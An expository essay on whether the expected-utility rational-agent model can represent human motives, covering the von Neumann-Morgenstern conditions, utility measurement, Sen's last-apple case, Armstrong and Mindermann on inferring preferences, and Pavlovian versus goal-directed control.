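# Whether the Rational-Agent Model Fits Human Motivation

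## What the rational-agent model says

Economists, philosophers and psychologists have shared the rational-agent model of choice since the middle of the twentieth century. It treats a person as having beliefs about how likely various events are and a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. The person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. As Stefánsson notes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, economists use the theory to explain, predict and prescribe choices. But hunger, fear, duty and the wish to think well of oneself also motivate people, and it is far from obvious that a single utility function can represent all of these motives.

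In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma describes someone deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. She thinks the boat is equally likely to be seaworthy or storm-damaged. For her, a year on the boat has a utility of 200 if it is seaworthy and 20 if it is damaged, while staying in her home town has a utility of 100 either way. The expected utility of living on the boat is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is more than 100, so she chooses the boat. It is easy to calculate this once the utilities are given, but difficult to explain where they come from.

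### Preferences, outcomes and lotteries

Decision theorists start from preferences and derive numerical utilities from them. To prefer A to B is to rank A above B, but theorists disagree about what this ranking is. Many economists equate it with what the person chooses or would choose. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), take it to be a judgement that one option is more desirable, and this judgement explains the choice. Some smokers light a cigarette while judging it better to abstain. They prefer smoking if preference means choice, but abstaining if it means judgement.

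An outcome is what the person might end up with, described fully enough to include everything about it that matters to her. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book extended the theory, included in an outcome everything that might happen to the person. So "getting the job" is an incomplete description if she also cares whether she lied to get it.

A lottery is a set of outcomes together with a probability for each. It need not involve gambling. Applying to a university is a lottery in this sense, and so, as a limiting case, is an outcome that is certain. If a lottery L gives outcomes x₁, x₂, … xₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, and u is the utility function, then its expected utility is

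EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Lotteries matter because a ranking alone does not give meaningful averages. Suppose someone ranks four outcomes, numbered 0, 2, 4 and 5 from worst to best. An even chance of the outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of those numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. But if the numbers record only the order, the top outcome could equally be numbered 10, and the second lottery would then have the higher average, 5. Early in the twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto concluded that numerical utility had no secure basis. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the solution to Frank Ramsey, who pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more than the order of someone's preferences. The mathematician John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version in 1944 with the economist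 Oskar Morgenstern.

### The four conditions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked what a person's preferences must be like for a utility function to fit them. In the notation used here, A ≽ B means that the person ranks A at least as high as B, A ≻ B that she strictly prefers A, and A ~ B that she is indifferent. The lottery pA + (1 − p)B gives A with probability p and B otherwise. Capital letters can stand for outcomes or lotteries.

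Completeness requires that for any options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The person prefers one of the two or is indifferent, and never lacks a view. If preference is equated with choice, this condition holds almost automatically, since a person who has to choose will choose something. Philosophers who think that some values share no common scale reject it.

Transitivity means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. For example, someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as milk, likes tea at least as much as milk. For a finite number of options, completeness and transitivity are enough to rank them all from worst to best, with ties allowed.

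Continuity requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p for which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. In words, some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one. This excludes any outcome so terrible that the person would refuse even the tiniest chance of it. Many people feel that they would accept no chance of death in exchange for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good reply, that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

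Independence is the condition that A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p above 0. Mixing the same third option into both A and B does not change which one a person prefers. If someone prefers a trip to Rome to a trip to Oslo, she also prefers a coin toss between Rome and staying at home to a coin toss between Oslo and staying at home. The two lotteries differ only when she gets to travel, and then she prefers Rome. Experimenters have found choices in which many people violate this condition, even though it looks harmless.

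*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also lists the condition that the person cares only about the final probabilities of the outcomes, not about whether one draw or several produced them. Other presentations treat this condition as a technicality.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any lotteries L and M, L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). This function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. Decision theorists call a result of this kind a representation theorem. Theirs takes the probabilities as given. Savage later proved a version that derives both the person's utilities and her degrees of belief from her preferences.

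### Measuring one person's utilities

A woman choosing among three careers ranks pilot (A) above teacher (B), and teacher above clerk (C). This ranking doesn't show whether she finds teaching nearly as good as flying or barely better than clerking. We can find out by offering her a choice between the teaching job for certain and a lottery that gives her the pilot job with probability p and the clerk job otherwise. She takes the lottery at p = 0.99 and the teaching job at p = 0.1. Continuity guarantees that she is indifferent at some p in between, say 0.7.

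Now set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. These two numbers are a free choice, much as the makers of a thermometer are free to choose where to write 0 and 100. The third number is not free. Since she is indifferent between B and the lottery, B must have the lottery's expected utility:

u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

The method also assigns utilities to outcomes she considers better than A or worse than C. Let D be running her own airline, and suppose she is indifferent between A for certain and an even chance of D or C. Then 1 = 0.5 × u(D) + 0.5 × 0, so u(D) = 2. Let E be unemployment, and suppose she is indifferent between C for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of E. Then 0 = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × u(E), so u(E) = −1.5.

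The model can now predict a choice she has not yet faced, between the teaching job and an even chance of the airline or unemployment. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1.5) = 0.25, and teaching has a utility of 0.7, so the model predicts that she will choose teaching. If she takes the gamble instead and her earlier answers still stand, she has broken at least one of the conditions and no utility function fits her.

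The same example shows why the theorem is true. Suppose she faces an even chance of teaching or clerking. By independence, she can replace the teaching job with the 70–30 lottery she finds equally good, and the result is as good to her as the original. She now has a 35% chance of A and a 65% chance of C. She can reduce any lottery over the three careers to a lottery between A and C in this way, and independence also ensures that she prefers a larger chance of A to a smaller one. The chance of A in the reduced lottery equals the expected utility of the original, which here is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35. She therefore ranks lotteries by expected utility.

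### What the numbers mean

The scale that puts A at 1, B at 0.7 and C at 0 is arbitrary. If A is 100 and C is 20, B becomes 20 + 0.7 × 80 = 76, and the model predicts the same choices. In general, if u fits a person, so does a × u + b for any positive a and any b. Temperature scales work the same way. 20 degrees Celsius is twice 10 degrees Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees. Similarly, A's value is about 1.43 times B's on the first scale (1 ÷ 0.7) and about 1.32 times B's on the second (100 ÷ 76), so it makes little sense to call one career 1.43 times as good as the other.

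The ratio between differences does stay the same when the scale changes. The gap between A and B is 3/7 of the gap between B and C on either scale (0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 24 ÷ 56). Thoma points out that these ratios are the same in all of one person's utility functions, and that decision theorists often use them to measure aversion to risk. The ratios can't be used to compare one person with another. Two people can have identical utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0 even if the options range from a dream come true to torment for one of them and from bad to quite bad for the other.

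Utility in this sense represents how a person ranks options, and that ranking need not follow her pleasure or self-interest. The early utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill used the word to mean pleasure and the absence of pain, which is one reason people confuse utility with pleasure. Thoma explains that if a theory of rational choice kept that meaning and required a person to maximise her own expected pleasure, she could never rationally make someone else happy at her own expense. The conditions contain no such restriction. A father who gives up his holiday to pay for his daughter's music lessons ranks the lessons above the holiday, and a utility function can represent that ranking whether or not he will enjoy the result or gain anything from it.

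It is less clear that utility measures how much a person likes something. *Expected utility* (2002) recalls that Savage warned against confusing von Neumann and Morgenstern's function with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations." The 0.7 in the example came from a choice about a gamble. The woman might feel that teaching lies halfway between clerking and flying, and still insist on a 70% chance because she hates to gamble. In that case 0.7 correctly predicts her choices between lotteries but is not an accurate measure of how she feels about the three careers.

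### Description, mechanism and norm

People who argue over the rational-agent model often have different claims in mind. The descriptive claim is that some utility function fits a person's choices. The mechanistic claim is that something in the person's mind or brain computes and compares utilities. The normative claim is that a rational person ought to have preferences that a utility function fits.

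A person's choices can fit the rational-agent model without her calculating expected utility, just as a thrown ball follows a parabola without solving equations. Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* says that rational decision makers "merely act as if" they maximise expected utility, and may lack the concept of it. Thoma adds that a person who can be represented as maximising expected utility may also be representable in some other way, so the theorem alone cannot show that the utilities it yields are her actual desires. Decision theorists disagree about what utility is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) contrasts those who treat it as a real quantity, such as strength of desire, with those who treat it only as a convenient way to represent preferences, a view it associates particularly with present-day economists. Conversely, a brain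 could score every option on one scale, but so noisily that the resulting choices fit no utility function.

The norm is also a separate claim. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, distinguish how people do decide from how "rational" people should. The first category covers normal people who have given the process no thought or cannot carry it out, so Bell, Raiffa and Tversky can uphold the standard without supposing that most people meet it. Nor does the norm require anyone to calculate expected utility. Thoma observes that expected utility could be a good standard for judging decisions but a bad method for making them, if people are poor at the calculation and do better with simple rules. The usual arguments for the norm concern the losses that someone incurs by breaking the model's conditions.

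Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the rational-agent model both as a description and as a norm, with separate arguments for each. Against the description, they argue that human motivation is not entirely reducible to preferences or utility functions, because people also act on reasons, including evaluative concepts. The separation matters because the two claims aren't tested by the same evidence. Inconsistent choices between lotteries count against the description, and brain recordings bear on mechanism, but neither settles what anyone ought to do.

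### Reward, drive, instinct and emotion

A utility function ranks outcomes. Reward, which is easily confused with utility, is an event in a learning system that strengthens whatever came just before it. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay about AI systems that learn by trial and error, gives the example of a person who presses a reward button whenever such a system puts trash in a trash can. The press strengthens the processes active at that moment, which probably concern the trash and the can, so the system may come to aim at tidiness rather than button presses. The essay suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". The writer Gwern disagreed, arguing in an exchange reported in *when is reward ever the optimization target* that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms.

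The two roles are hard to separate in people. In slides from 2026, De Font Reaulx asks what could serve as reward in a human. It would have to be simple enough to correspond to inborn signals, but also something of basic value that the person tries to achieve. Sweetness easily meets the first requirement. It strengthens the habit of eating fruit, but this does not mean that everyone who eats fruit is seeking sweetness.

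Drives, instincts and emotions also move people, and they may or may not fit into a utility function. A drive is a motive that arises from a bodily or social need, such as hunger or the wish to be liked. An instinct is an inborn tendency to respond to a certain kind of cue in a certain way, such as freezing at a sudden noise, and the person need not have a goal in mind. An emotion, such as fear, anger or shame, is a passing state that combines a feeling, changes in the body and a view of the situation, usually with an urge to act in certain ways.

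When emotion affects a choice, it can be hard to tell whether the model has failed. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models, describes two views from research on people. The first is that emotion overrides deliberation and makes people break the conditions. The second is that emotion changes people's preferences but leaves their choices consistent, so a frightened person who refuses every gamble has a different utility function while the fear lasts.

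Defenders of the rational-agent model hold that a utility function can represent any human motive, selfish or not, if the outcomes include everything the person cares about. Critics who focus on instincts and bodily drives reply that these can produce behaviour that serves none of the person's goals. Some philosophers of emotion argue that people act out of anger, grief or joy without trying to bring anything about. Others, including the economist Amartya Sen, hold that a promise or a duty gives a person a reason to act that is not just another preference. Those who study self-image argue that people choose partly to keep a good opinion of their own character, so they care about what an act reveals about them as well as what it achieves.

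## The case that a utility function can represent any human motive

Economists have done the most to defend the rational-agent model as a description of people. They can agree that hunger, vanity and duty all move people and still hold that a single utility function can score the outcomes each motive makes attractive.

### Behaving as if

The economist Milton Friedman gave one well-known defence in a 1953 essay. *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, a later book about the essay that shares its title, describes it as the most cited, influential and controversial work on method in twentieth-century economics. Friedman argued that we can predict fairly well where a tree's leaves will be densest by supposing that each leaf deliberately seeks as much sunlight as it can get, knows the relevant physics and can move instantly to any free spot. Leaves do none of this, but the prediction still works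 because they grow better where there is more sun.

Friedman also used the example of an expert billiard player, which had appeared in his earlier work with Leonard Savage on choices involving risk. The player makes his shots as if he knew the formulas for the best angles. He doesn't know them, but he would not be an expert if he couldn't reach roughly the same results. Friedman said that firms likewise behave as if they were maximising their expected returns. In his view, the only test of such a hypothesis is whether its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose.

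Friedman held that a hypothesis should include a statement of where it works. His example was the formula for a body falling in a vacuum, s = ½gt², which works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof and very badly for a feather. It also fails for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, because it predicts that the ball will keep accelerating, while a real ball reaches its top speed well before it lands. So his defence lets economists ignore how people decide wherever the predictions succeed, but it cannot show in advance that they will succeed for anger or addiction. He also thought the ordinary explanation of the leaves, that sunlight makes them grow, was better than his invented one, because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived more tests. A psychologist could make the same argument for a theory of how people actually make decisions.

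### Several wants, one function

It is tempting to think that someone with many different wants can't be maximising one thing. Suppose a woman has 10 free hours a week, which she divides between practising the cello (x hours) and seeing friends (y hours), and suppose her utility function is

u(x, y) = 3 ln x + 2 ln y.

The logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so the first hour of either activity matters more to her than the sixth. An extra hour of practice adds about 3/x to her utility, and an extra hour with friends adds about 2/y. She gains by moving time towards whichever activity adds more, until 3/x = 2/y. Since x + y = 10, this gives 6 hours of practice and 4 hours with friends. Her utility is then about 8.15, compared with 8.05 for an even split and 8.03 for 7 hours of practice and 3 with friends.

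Neither want is a means to the other, and she doesn't need a further want, such as pleasure, that both serve. She is following one fixed function when she puts the cello away and goes out to dinner, though someone watching might conclude that she had changed her mind about what matters. The function does require a rate at which she would trade practice for company. It is much harder to say whether people have such a rate for everything they value.

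Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argue that a fixed utility function can also explain wants that seem to change. For example, someone who hears a lot of good music often comes to want more of it, as if her taste had shifted. In their account, people want things they produce from goods, time and skill, such as music appreciation, rather than the goods themselves. Her utility function is U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else. The function stays the same throughout her life, but past listening builds up skill, so an hour of music yields more appreciation than it used to. Because each unit of appreciation now takes her less time, she consumes more of it.

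Heroin works the other way round. The user wants euphoria, but each episode of it makes later euphoria harder to produce. Suppose 10 doses at first give 10 units of euphoria, and later each dose gives only half a unit. A user who settles for 8 units now needs 16 doses. She uses more of the drug and enjoys it less, although her tastes haven't changed. Stigler and Becker also explain fashion without a change in tastes. People want social distinction, and the clothes that provide it keep changing. This is why fashion concentrates on short-lived things that other people see, rather than on things like engine pistons.

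Stigler and Becker had a good reason to assume fixed tastes. An economist who can attribute any change in behaviour to a change in tastes can explain anything, and they complained of the "endless degrees of freedom" this gives. If tastes are fixed, economists must explain changes in behaviour by prices and incomes, which leads to predictions that could fail. For example, Stigler and Becker predict that a tax on a harmfully addictive good will reduce addicts' use of it only slightly, while a tax on a beneficially addictive one will reduce its use a lot.

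They also claimed more than a defender of the model needs by arguing that economists could usefully treat tastes as similar among all people. They admitted that nobody could prove their thesis directly and asked readers to judge it by its usefulness. But nobody can directly observe a listener's stock of musical skill or a drug user's capacity for euphoria. An economist who may assume whatever amounts fit the data therefore regains some of the freedom that fixed tastes were supposed to remove.

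### The common-sense picture of action

Everyday explanations of behaviour already contain something like utilities and probabilities. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, give the example of Franz, who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino at Starbucks. He wants coffee and believes there is coffee at Starbucks but none in the office. Decision theory expresses the same explanation in numbers, using utilities for wants and probabilities for beliefs. The philosopher David Lewis thought decision theory was the core of our "common-sense theory of persons". Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, reports that nearly all decision theorists and philosophers of the social sciences take a similar view.

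A belief-desire explanation gives both the cause of an act and the person's reason for it. It also seems able to explain any new motive. A man who returns a lost wallet wants its owner to have it back, or wants to be honest. A woman who slams a door wants her husband to know that she is angry. Sen holds that people can act on commitments that are not their own goals, but the philosopher Philip Pettit defends the idea that all action aims at the agent's goals. Some philosophers of emotion would also deny that the woman needs to want anything from slamming the door.

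Even if every act has a desire behind it, this supports only part of the model. Franz's walk is evidence that he wanted coffee, but not that he ranks coffee against tea, sleep and his mother's approval, or that such a ranking would be transitive and satisfy independence. A person could have a desire behind every act and still have desires that don't form one ordering.

### The last apple

Some choices look inconsistent until we know why the person made them. Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) describes a dinner guest who would like the last apple in the fruit basket but takes nothing, out of decency. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one.

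If the outcomes are "an apple" and "nothing", no utility function fits the guest's choices. The first choice requires u(nothing) > u(apple), and the second requires u(apple) ≥ u(nothing). Her choices also violate what economists call contraction consistency, the condition that someone who picks an option from a large set should still pick it from any smaller set that contains it. The guest takes the apple from the larger set but refuses it in the smaller one.

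The defender's reply is that these descriptions leave out something she cares about. Taking the last apple deprives the other guests, and taking one of two doesn't. So there are three outcomes, and we can give them these utilities:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Taking the last apple | 0 |
| Taking nothing | 1 |
| Taking an apple when another remains | 2 |

A utility function can include good manners. If a person assigns 0 to taking the last apple in a basket, 1 to taking nothing, and 2 to taking an apple when another remains, she will leave a single apple but take one of two. Both choices maximise the same function.

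Sometimes a person's beliefs explain choices that seem inconsistent. In a 1957 example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a customer orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. He doesn't want frog's legs, but he takes them as a sign of a good cook, and he prefers steak to chicken if the cook is good. His choices fit a utility function once we treat "steak from a good cook" and "steak from a doubtful cook" as different outcomes.

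Sen drew a different lesson from such cases. He argued that no one can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as aims, values or norms. The table above illustrates his point. An observer who knew nothing about table manners and saw only the guest's choices would have no reason to treat the last apple as a different outcome from any other apple.

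In a later paper, *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) accepted that a suitably formulated account of maximising can accommodate people who care about how a choice comes about, including who makes it. The guest might happily eat the last apple if her host put it on her plate. But Sen added that the regularities economists usually expect in people's choices would then need significant modification. Contraction consistency, for example, fails when the options are described only as apples.

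### A function that fits anything

A defender can take redescription further than in the table by also treating "taking nothing from a basket of one" and "taking nothing from a basket of two" as different outcomes. The guest's two choices would then have no outcome in common, so they would be consistent whatever she did. If every change in circumstances creates a new outcome, no one's choices can ever be inconsistent.

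The extreme case is a function that assigns 1 to whatever a person did and 0 to everything she could have done instead. Such a function fits a saint, a thief and someone who changes her mind every minute. It would also fit a falling stone, with 1 assigned to falling and 0 to hovering. If every possible pattern of behaviour fits some utility function, we learn nothing about humans from the fact that their behaviour fits one. Such a function doesn't help us predict anything either, because we have to know what the person will do before we can write it down.

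This is a serious objection to the claim that a utility function can represent any motive. Defenders can answer it in two ways, but both make the claim less general.

One response is to limit what counts as a different outcome. Thoma argues that even economists who identify preference with choice must describe a person's options in a way that fits her beliefs about them. If the guest hadn't noticed that the apple was the last one, "taking the last apple" could not explain why she left it. A stricter rule would treat two outcomes as different only when someone could reasonably prefer one to the other. It would distinguish a rude act from a polite one, but not an apple taken on Tuesday from an identical apple taken on Wednesday. But somebody has to decide which preferences are reasonable, and the pattern of choices won't settle that. The rule therefore brings back the outside considerations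 that Sen said were needed.

The other answer is to demand predictions, by estimating the function from some choices and testing it on others. If the cellist maximises 3 ln x + 2 ln y, she will spend 3 hours practising and 2 with friends in a week when she has 5 hours free. If she spends all 5 on the cello, that function is wrong. Similarly, explaining the guest's behaviour by her concern for the others has little value unless it also predicts choices beyond the two baskets of apples, such as that she will leave the last slice of cake, and will take the last apple when she is alone in her own kitchen.

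I think the demand for predictions is the better answer, because it turns the defenders' claim into a prediction about how people behave, which critics can test. But experiments on whether people choose consistently can then count against the claim.

### The same behaviour, opposite goals

People make mistakes, so their behaviour depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could infer both from behaviour alone. Their practical concern was AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching them, but the result applies to any observer.

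Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a goal R, which scores each act in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the goal into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and blunders. If π lists what she does in every situation, then p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows π in full, so further watching would add nothing.

Suppose she takes an umbrella whenever it rains. The obvious account is that she wants to stay dry and is good at getting what she wants, but others fit equally well:

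| Goal | How she turns the goal into action | What she does in the rain |
|---|---|---|
| To stay dry | Picks the act that serves the goal best | Takes an umbrella |
| To get wet | Picks the act that serves the goal worst | Takes an umbrella |
| To do exactly what she does | Picks the act that serves the goal best | Takes an umbrella |
| None | Follows a fixed list of acts | Takes an umbrella |

The second row works for any goal R and any planner p. Let −R be the goal with the sign of every score reversed, and let −p be the planner that acts on the opposite of any goal it receives. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The two minus signs cancel, so the perverse woman who wants to get wet behaves like the sensible one in every situation. The third row uses the function that gives 1 to whatever she did and 0 to everything else.

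When theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Adding two minus signs to a program for the sensible woman turns it into a program for the perverse one, so the two are about equally simple. The last two rows are even simpler, because any account that fits her must contain enough information to produce π, and these rows contain little else.

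A realistic account would probably be longer, because it must also state how large each of her biases is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of this effect for each person and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic account is more complex, but they don't prove it. Their proofs about the other accounts also depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the realistic account is a single character. But in any language that can express operations such as reversing a sign in a few steps, the simplest account need not be the true one.

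An observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must already share some of these assumptions. A common assumption in machine learning is that people make random errors but choose better options more often. This rules out the perverse woman, but it is too strong, because human errors are often systematic. The rational-agent model makes the even stronger assumption that people always choose what they rank highest. Anyone who relies on it has to treat every mistake as a preference, even though a student who fails an exam she could have passed may not have wanted to fail.

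Information about how a person reaches a decision can help show what she wants. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites. If we could see that she estimated her chances from the cards and called because they were high, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would still have to identify correctly which process in her brain was that estimate.

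A utility function can still predict her behaviour, since every account in the table makes the same predictions. But a function can fit what she does without describing what she wants, and anyone who hopes to help her, or to say when she has made a mistake, needs to know what she wants.

### Sotala's objection and the replies

In 2010 the writer Kaj Sotala accepted that an "insanely complex utility function" could in principle model a person's preferences, but he argued against using one. He said infinitely many other models were possible, and he wanted the one that was most useful and least likely to mislead. He thought utility functions were a good tool for designing an artificial agent with stable preferences, but poorly suited to describing people, whose preferences are not stable.

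His main example of an alternative was decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. It starts from expected utility and adds features of real deliberation one at a time. Suppose option A pays 200 if it rains and loses 200 if it doesn't, while option B loses 500 if it rains and pays 500 if it doesn't. If the chance of rain is 60%, A's expected utility is 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 200 = 40 and B's is −100, so a rational agent would choose A every time. In decision field theory, the person's attention moves back and forth between rain and sunshine, and her preference shifts toward B while she thinks about sunshine. She chooses when her preference for one option reaches a threshold, so she may pick A on one day and B on the next.

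The theory also allows for a starting bias from past experience and gives different weight to earlier and later thoughts. The pull of a reward and the fear of a loss both grow as the person comes closer to acting, and fear grows faster. Under the theory, people in a hurry tend to stay with what they already have because they stop deliberating before the better option can overtake it. Sotala thought even this theory was too tidy, since it assumes that a given outcome always has the same value for the person.

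Several readers disagreed with Sotala. One said that economics already predicts behaviour quite well from a very simple model, and doubted that a theory tested in artificial laboratory tasks would do better outside them. Another proposed a function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does, and concluded that nothing was wrong with utility-based models. This is the triviality objection presented as a defence, and it doesn't answer Sotala, who had already granted that some function would fit. A third asked whether he meant that utility functions fail to describe what people do or what they value, which are different complaints.

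One reader replied that the research was hopeful because it separates what people want from shifts of attention and noise. Decision field theory does keep the payoffs of ordinary utility theory, but it changes how they lead to a choice. So it counts against the claim that people always choose the option with the highest expected utility, but leaves open whether they have a utility function that they follow badly. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies here too, so a psychologist has to assume something about how the noise works to separate it from what people want.

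### A summary of choices or a state of mind

Friedman's leaves don't want sunlight, and his defence doesn't require anything in a person's head to correspond to a utility function. But the coffee explanation is true only if Franz really wanted coffee. Dietrich and List use "behaviourism" for the view that utility only summarises choices, and "mentalism" for the view that it represents a real state of mind, even if in simplified form.

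In 2008, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strong form of behaviourism they called "mindless economics". They held that only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories which imply the same choices are equivalent. Dietrich and List reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with its subject. Archaeologists study broken pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories need them, and economists' best theories contain things that play the role of beliefs and preferences. Dietrich and List argue that economists should provisionally accept that these beliefs and preferences are real too, unless they have reason to doubt the theories.

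They use a version of Sen's apple example to show why this matters in practice. A guest who prefers large apples is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and takes the medium one. If there is no large one, he takes the small one. He may have complicated preferences about apples in different settings, he may be following a rule of politeness, or he may want the other guests to approve of him. These explanations imply the same choices at the table, but different answers if we ask him why, and perhaps different behaviour when nobody is watching.

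Mentalism does not imply that people have a single utility function. Dietrich and List reject as dogma the idea that economic theories must describe people as maximising something. They mention Herbert Simon's proposal that people settle for an option that is good enough, and Gerd Gigerenzer's that they use quick and simple rules, and say that only research can show which theory is best. Dietrich and List identify mental states by the role they play, but *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that hypotheses about such states reduce to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. If so, there is no sharp line between mentalism and behaviourism.

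Thoma wants to keep common-sense explanations but sides with the behaviourists about utility. Ordinary desires have simple objects, such as drinking some coffee. The preferences in decision theory concern fully described outcomes, such as drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when she isn't running late, with enough left for her flatmate. Someone who reaches for a mug without much thought may want coffee without having any attitude to the full description. Thoma also notes that impulse, habit, obligation and careful calculation all produce choices. A theory that doesn't specify mental causes can cover them all, along with the choices of rats and pigeons, as long as the choices are consistent.

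The claim that a utility function can represent any motive is probably safest if "represent" means only that the function summarises the choices the motive helped to produce. This is a very weak sense of the word, because we can't tell from the function whether a person whose choices were influenced by duty or fear weighed one against the other.

Okasha (2015) argues in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that the right reading depends on the purpose. He prefers mentalism for describing people, but holds that we cannot do without behaviourism for saying how they ought to choose. A review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* suggests why the behaviourist reading gives only limited guidance. If what a person chooses is always what she prefers, the theory can require her choices to be consistent but offers little help with a new kind of choice. On this reading, a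 guest deciding for the first time whether to take the last apple will reveal her preference whichever way she chooses.

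## The case that instincts and bodily drives escape the model

Defenders of the rational-agent model assume that people act for the sake of outcomes, which can be as subtle as not being seen to take the last apple. Some behaviour doesn't seem to fit this assumption. Animals sometimes respond to a cue in a way that makes them lose the reward it signals, and people do the same in a milder form.

### Why evolution would build many motives

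Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that the animals it produces do not aim at having descendants. They described organisms as executors of adaptations, which carry out the responses that helped their ancestors reproduce, whether or not those responses help now. A taste for sugar once led people to ripe fruit, and it now leads them to doughnuts as well.

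An animal that aimed only at reproduction would have to work out which of today's acts lead to surviving offspring years later. It also couldn't learn from experience to avoid a threat that kills on the first encounter. *Action versus valence in decision making* (Guitart-Masip, Duzel and colleagues, 2014) suggests that inborn reactions to things like mortal threats are knowledge that evolution perfected in ancestral environments. An animal born with the right reaction doesn't need to learn it, and this large advantage can outweigh the occasional mistakes the reaction causes in unusual surroundings.

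The rational-agent model can accommodate many drives. One utility function can cover both of the wants of the cellist who divided her week between practice and friends, and an animal could weigh hunger against thirst in the same way. Fixed reactions are harder to fit into the model because an animal may produce them without comparing outcomes.

### Three ways of controlling behaviour

*The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes three systems that control what animals and people do. A woman who walks to a café every morning for a pastry can illustrate them.

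Under goal-directed control, she thinks ahead. She knows the street on the left leads to the café and the café sells pastries, and she considers how much she wants a pastry now. If she hears that the café has closed, or has just eaten, she changes her route at once.

Under habitual control, she turns left because turning left has worked out before. Her brain relies on a stored value for the turn, without predicting where the turn leads. If the café closes, she may keep turning left for several days, until enough disappointments have lowered that value.

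Under Pavlovian control, a cue that predicts something good or bad triggers an inborn reaction. A person who has learned that the smell of baking predicts pastry is drawn towards the smell without having learned to approach it. She would feel the same pull even if walking towards the smell took her further from the bakery door.

Goal-directed control is close to what the rational-agent model describes. A habit is a cruder version of it, since the value it assigns to an act still comes from the act's past results. A Pavlovian response doesn't depend on the consequences of the act, past or future.

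Dayan and colleagues propose that goal-directed control tends to dominate early in training, because it makes better use of limited experience, and that habit takes over later, because searching through possible consequences is laborious and prone to error. They expect Pavlovian responses to interfere more with habits than with goal-directed acts, since someone who is thinking about consequences can foresee the harm.

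### Animals that lose food by reaching for it

Keller and Marian Breland, who ran an Arkansas company called Animal Behavior Enterprises, used food to train pigs and raccoons to pick up oversized coins and put them in a bank. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, the pigs began pushing the coins with their snouts, as pigs do when they root for food, and the raccoons rubbed the coins together in their forepaws, as if washing them. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes a series of such failures. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) point out that the animals seemed to have learned their tasks well before the trouble emerged with continued training. The coin had come to predict food, so the animals treated it like food and had trouble letting it go.

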